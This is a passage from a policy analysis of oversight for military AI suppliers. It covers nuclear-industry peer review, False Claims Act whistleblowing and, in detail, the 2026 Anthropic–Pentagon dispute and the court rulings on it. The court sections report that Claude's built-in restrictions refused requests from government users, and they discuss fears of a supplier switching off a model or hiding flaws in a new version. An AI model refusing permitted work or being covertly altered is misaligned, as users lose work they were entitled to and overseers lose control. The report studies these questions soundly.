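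INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The grades also affect what a company pays the industry's mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO. Rees (1994) titled his book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

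Peer pressure did not always work without the regulator. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the management, and the company's top executives left in 1988. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the commission had shown that it would close the plant.

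American reactors improved on several measures. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns, and by the late 1990s it usually had fewer than one a year. Plants' output rose from less than 60% of the maximum to nearly 90% by 2000. Workers also received much less radiation.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with outsiders the way King and Lenox did. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some troubled plants closed. In the 1990s, changes in electricity markets made it more profitable to keep a plant running. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that both INPO and the commission had missed. Still, the shutdown of Peach Bottom suggests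 that inspections by other companies work better when someone can act on them.

A defence ministry could copy parts of this arrangement. Security-cleared engineers from each supplier could inspect other suppliers' testing, and the ministry could reveal the grades at a closed meeting and link them to profit. INPO's grades have put pressure on managers even though the public never sees them. But while an accident at one nuclear plant can hurt the whole industry, an arms company may win contracts from a competitor whose recogniser kills civilians, so it has less reason to help that competitor improve. Companies would also worry about showing their methods to a rival. The ministry would therefore have to supply more of the pressure that came from shared fear in the nuclear industry.

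### Paying insiders to report fraud

A company's own employees often know that a declaration is false long before an inspector does. The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against suppliers cheating the Union army, gives them a financial reason to report it. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee or anyone else with evidence may sue on the government's behalf. The whistleblower usually receives 15–25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case and 25–30% if it does not.

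The US Department of Justice reported recovering more than $6.8 billion under the False Claims Act in the year to September 2025, a record. Most of the money came from health care, where the government pays for a very large number of small transactions. Defence cybersecurity cases are newer and smaller.

A manufacturer's declaration can be far from the truth. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, told the Pentagon that it had scored 104 on the security standard, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after a government subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

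A company that could save $390,000 by faking compliance, and would owe $4.6 million if caught, could expect to profit from lying unless the chance of discovery was above about 8%. Rewarding insiders who report false claims can raise that chance without adding assessors. These rewards matter more while Phase II is suspended because, as NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* points out, a company's signed affirmation is a representation to the government.

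The act could also support AI safety requirements, but only precise ones. A court could hardly call a promise to supply "responsible AI" false, because it is too vague. But if a company claims that its recogniser attacked the wrong vehicle in fewer than one in 1,000 desert trials, and the real rate was higher, a court could find that claim false. The company cannot certify that it ran a test and then plead that it never looked at the results, because the law treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. However, if the contract does not mention netting, the company can leave it out of its tests without making a false claim.

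Cases are also slow. MORSECORP settled more than four years after it reported the false score, and an army could fight a whole war with a faulty recogniser in that time. On a secret programme, an employee who showed classified test results to a lawyer who lacked clearance could face prosecution. The government would need to give employees a secure way to report fraud and protect them from retaliation.

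### Auditors for the largest AI companies

On 29 September 2026 technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

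The same administration had suspended outside audits for tens of thousands of defence suppliers in July. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because six very large companies can afford auditors and will not use up the supply. But if each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as those in Gujarat.

The commitments announced so far concern companies' general safety controls and do not appear to set requirements for military use. An audit might still help the Pentagon, for instance by revealing that a company does not track changes to its models. But an auditor without security clearance could not see how a model behaves on a classified network.

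The accord also leaves out many military suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection have agreements with the Pentagon for classified work but are not among the six. A weapons company that trains its own target recogniser has made no commitment under the accord either.

The Pentagon could get more from these audits by writing its own terms into contracts. It could require auditors to use staff with security clearances, examine the exact version that troops will use, and send their findings to the Pentagon as well as to the company. The contract should also let the Pentagon withhold payment or stop using the model after a bad report, because a voluntary accord gives the auditor no power to do either.

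## What happens when a supplier sets limits that its military customer rejects?

Both the Pentagon and its suppliers can write terms into a contract. Anthropic forbade two military uses of its Claude models, and when it refused to drop those limits, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. The dispute is an unusually well-documented example of what a supplier can lose by restricting how the armed forces use its product.

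### From contract to blacklist

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

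That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

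Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said he would otherwise declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

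The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

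Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. On 9 March the company challenged one in San Francisco and the other in Washington.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argues that an elected government should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not Anthropic's management. If every supplier added its own exceptions, a commander would need to know which company's model was inside each tool and what that company objected to. A company that dislikes the government's policy can decline to sell to it.

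The other argument is that the military may not be able to rely on the supplier during an operation. Michael's memo warned that a hostile supplier might disable its model during a war, or hide a change in a new version that testers would struggle to find. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a similar point about suppliers that reserve control over lawful military uses. Thayer's think tank is close to the administration, and he filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

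Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. This is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case, because an officer with a missile a few minutes away cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael added that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

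### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that it knew from training and testing Claude how the model fails, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Permission for "any lawful use" does not solve this problem, because US policy sets no maximum error rate for autonomous weapons. A use could therefore be lawful in principle even though a particular model was too unreliable for it. The Pentagon would still have to test the weapon, but a supplier that already knows its model is unsuitable can save the testers from having to find that out themselves.

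For the surveillance limit, Amodei argued instead that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. An agency might lawfully hold many scattered records about a person, and a model could combine such records for millions of people. Better models might eventually remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would make this surveillance easier. The Pentagon's argument about elected government is therefore stronger against the surveillance limit, since Anthropic has special knowledge of Claude's errors but not of how closely a government should watch its citizens.

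Anthropic also said that the government had punished it for its views. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which is the usual outcome when two sides cannot agree on a contract. The government's measures went much further, and Anthropic estimated that they would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they all stayed in force.

On the technical risk, the company gave evidence that it cannot alter or switch off a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government did not contest this in San Francisco. It argued instead that future versions might contain hidden flaws, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque model.

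### Why the courts disagreed

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Struck down the designation, 27 August 2026 | Upheld the designation 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, held that the 2010 law is about covert sabotage and does not cover a company that argues openly over contract terms. She also found no sign that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, such as ending the contract, as the law requires.

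Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In his memo, Michael gave the company's "increasingly hostile" behaviour in the press as one reason the risk it posed had grown, and Hegseth attacked its "rhetoric" and ideology in his announcement. The government therefore had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin decided that it had not shown this. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation and had earlier threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security. Anthropic had also received no warning or chance to correct mistakes about how its technology works. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

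Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk and noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

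The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks.

Part of the disagreement comes from the laws. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

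The courts also looked at different technical risks. Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model does not fully resolve the majority's concern, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company doing anything. Testing on realistic military tasks should reveal many such refusals, but probably not all. The best-known refusal is weak evidence about military models because it involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

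Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* indicates that she disagreed about the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

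Rao described Claude at the same hearing as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large model the Pentagon buys is also a black box. If opacity were enough, the Pentagon could exclude any of its AI suppliers, so the case against Anthropic has to depend on how Claude had behaved and on whether the Pentagon trusts the company. Lin thought that losing trust in a company for criticising the government could not justify such a severe penalty. The majority was much more willing to leave that judgement to the Pentagon.

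### After the rulings

The rulings left Anthropic partly excluded. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order for contractors to stop all business with the company. The designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors run or supply. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

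The administration has not been consistent. In April, according to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, although the agency is part of the Pentagon. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Later that month, Anthropic joined the White House accord on AI safety.

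On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

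### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Those suppliers' full contracts are not public, but OpenAI published parts of its agreement, which it announced hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and journalists have described Google's.

| Supplier | Permitted use | Limits on weapons and surveillance | Control of safeguards |
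|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Many military and intelligence uses | Prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Could not change or switch off an installed model |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control; a later amendment bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters |
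| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | States that the models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google helps to adjust the filters at the government's request and has no veto |

OpenAI's limit on weapons adds little to the existing rules. It applies only where those rules already require human control. Directive 3000.09 does not always require it, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. The amendment on surveillance goes further, though the word "intentional" may exclude data about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else. Google's statement of its models' intended uses reads more like a warning than a prohibition.

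OpenAI's safety filters are harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's argument. A supplier that runs the model and its filters has more practical power to interrupt an operation than one that only has a contract clause. Unless private terms restrict how OpenAI can use that power, the Pentagon's willingness to accept the filters suggests that it objected less to technical control than to a company keeping the right to say no. Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" in what The Information described as an internal memo.

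### The power to end contracts

The president's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security gives the government a milder way to respond to such disputes. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the memorandum lets the government end contracts with suppliers that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. Klare sees this as an attempt to stop other companies from imposing limits as Anthropic did.

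The government could already end most contracts at will, usually by paying the supplier's costs to that point. The memorandum matters more because it states when officials should use that power. The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" should protect a company that raises a single objection. But the passage Klare quotes does not distinguish between a supplier that refuses to remove a safeguard and one that keeps warning about the same fault, so a nervous company might avoid doing either.

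Ending a contract is a proportionate response to a disagreement about its terms. The company loses that customer's business, whereas being designated a supply-chain risk can also drive away contractors that use its products.

The memorandum also bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens, and requires rigorous testing. These rules partly address Anthropic's two concerns but adopt neither of its limits. The government can still carry out authorised, lawful surveillance on any scale, and it decides when an AI system is reliable enough to use in a weapon.

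### Will suppliers still disclose limits?

The dispute gives companies a financial reason to keep quiet about limits. If a designation would cost a company $2 billion in sales, a 10% chance of one would cost it $200 million on average, as much as Anthropic's entire agreement with the Pentagon. A company that wanted only to make money would do so unless silence was also expensive, for example because hiding a known danger could cost it its protection from lawsuits.

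Some evidence suggests that the measures frightened other companies. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. In a separate brief, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the risks. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the September ruling adds to contractors' uncertainty. But the customer figure comes from Anthropic, and the trade associations and employees were supporting it in court. Companies' stated fears are also weaker evidence than what they later tell the Pentagon.

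It is also unclear what suppliers will learn from this. Anthropic told the Pentagon privately about Claude's weaknesses for months, and the negotiations stayed polite. The Pentagon acted after the company insisted on binding limits and defended them in public. A cautious competitor might keep reporting faults in private but stop asking for prohibitions. That would preserve much of the information testers need but remove a check that does not depend on the Pentagon.

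Anthropic is also an unusual company, founded to promote AI safety and earning most of its revenue from customers outside defence. News reports said its revenue was growing in the spring and early summer, although Lin's temporary order had by then blocked many of the measures. A start-up that sells only to the army could not take the same risk. If the full appeals court overturns the September ruling, companies may conclude that the government cannot easily punish a supplier in this way.

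Better evidence would come from comparing the lists of known weaknesses that suppliers gave the Pentagon before and after February 2026. Those lists are mostly secret, but auditors with security clearances could check whether they have become shorter or vaguer.

A contract could also require the supplier to list every use for which it considers the model unreliable, and forbid the Pentagon from excluding the supplier for an honest entry. A named official could then approve a listed use after testing it, and take responsibility for the result. This might have settled much of the argument about weapons, where Anthropic objected that Claude was not ready, but it would not have settled the one about surveillance, because no test result would have removed that objection.
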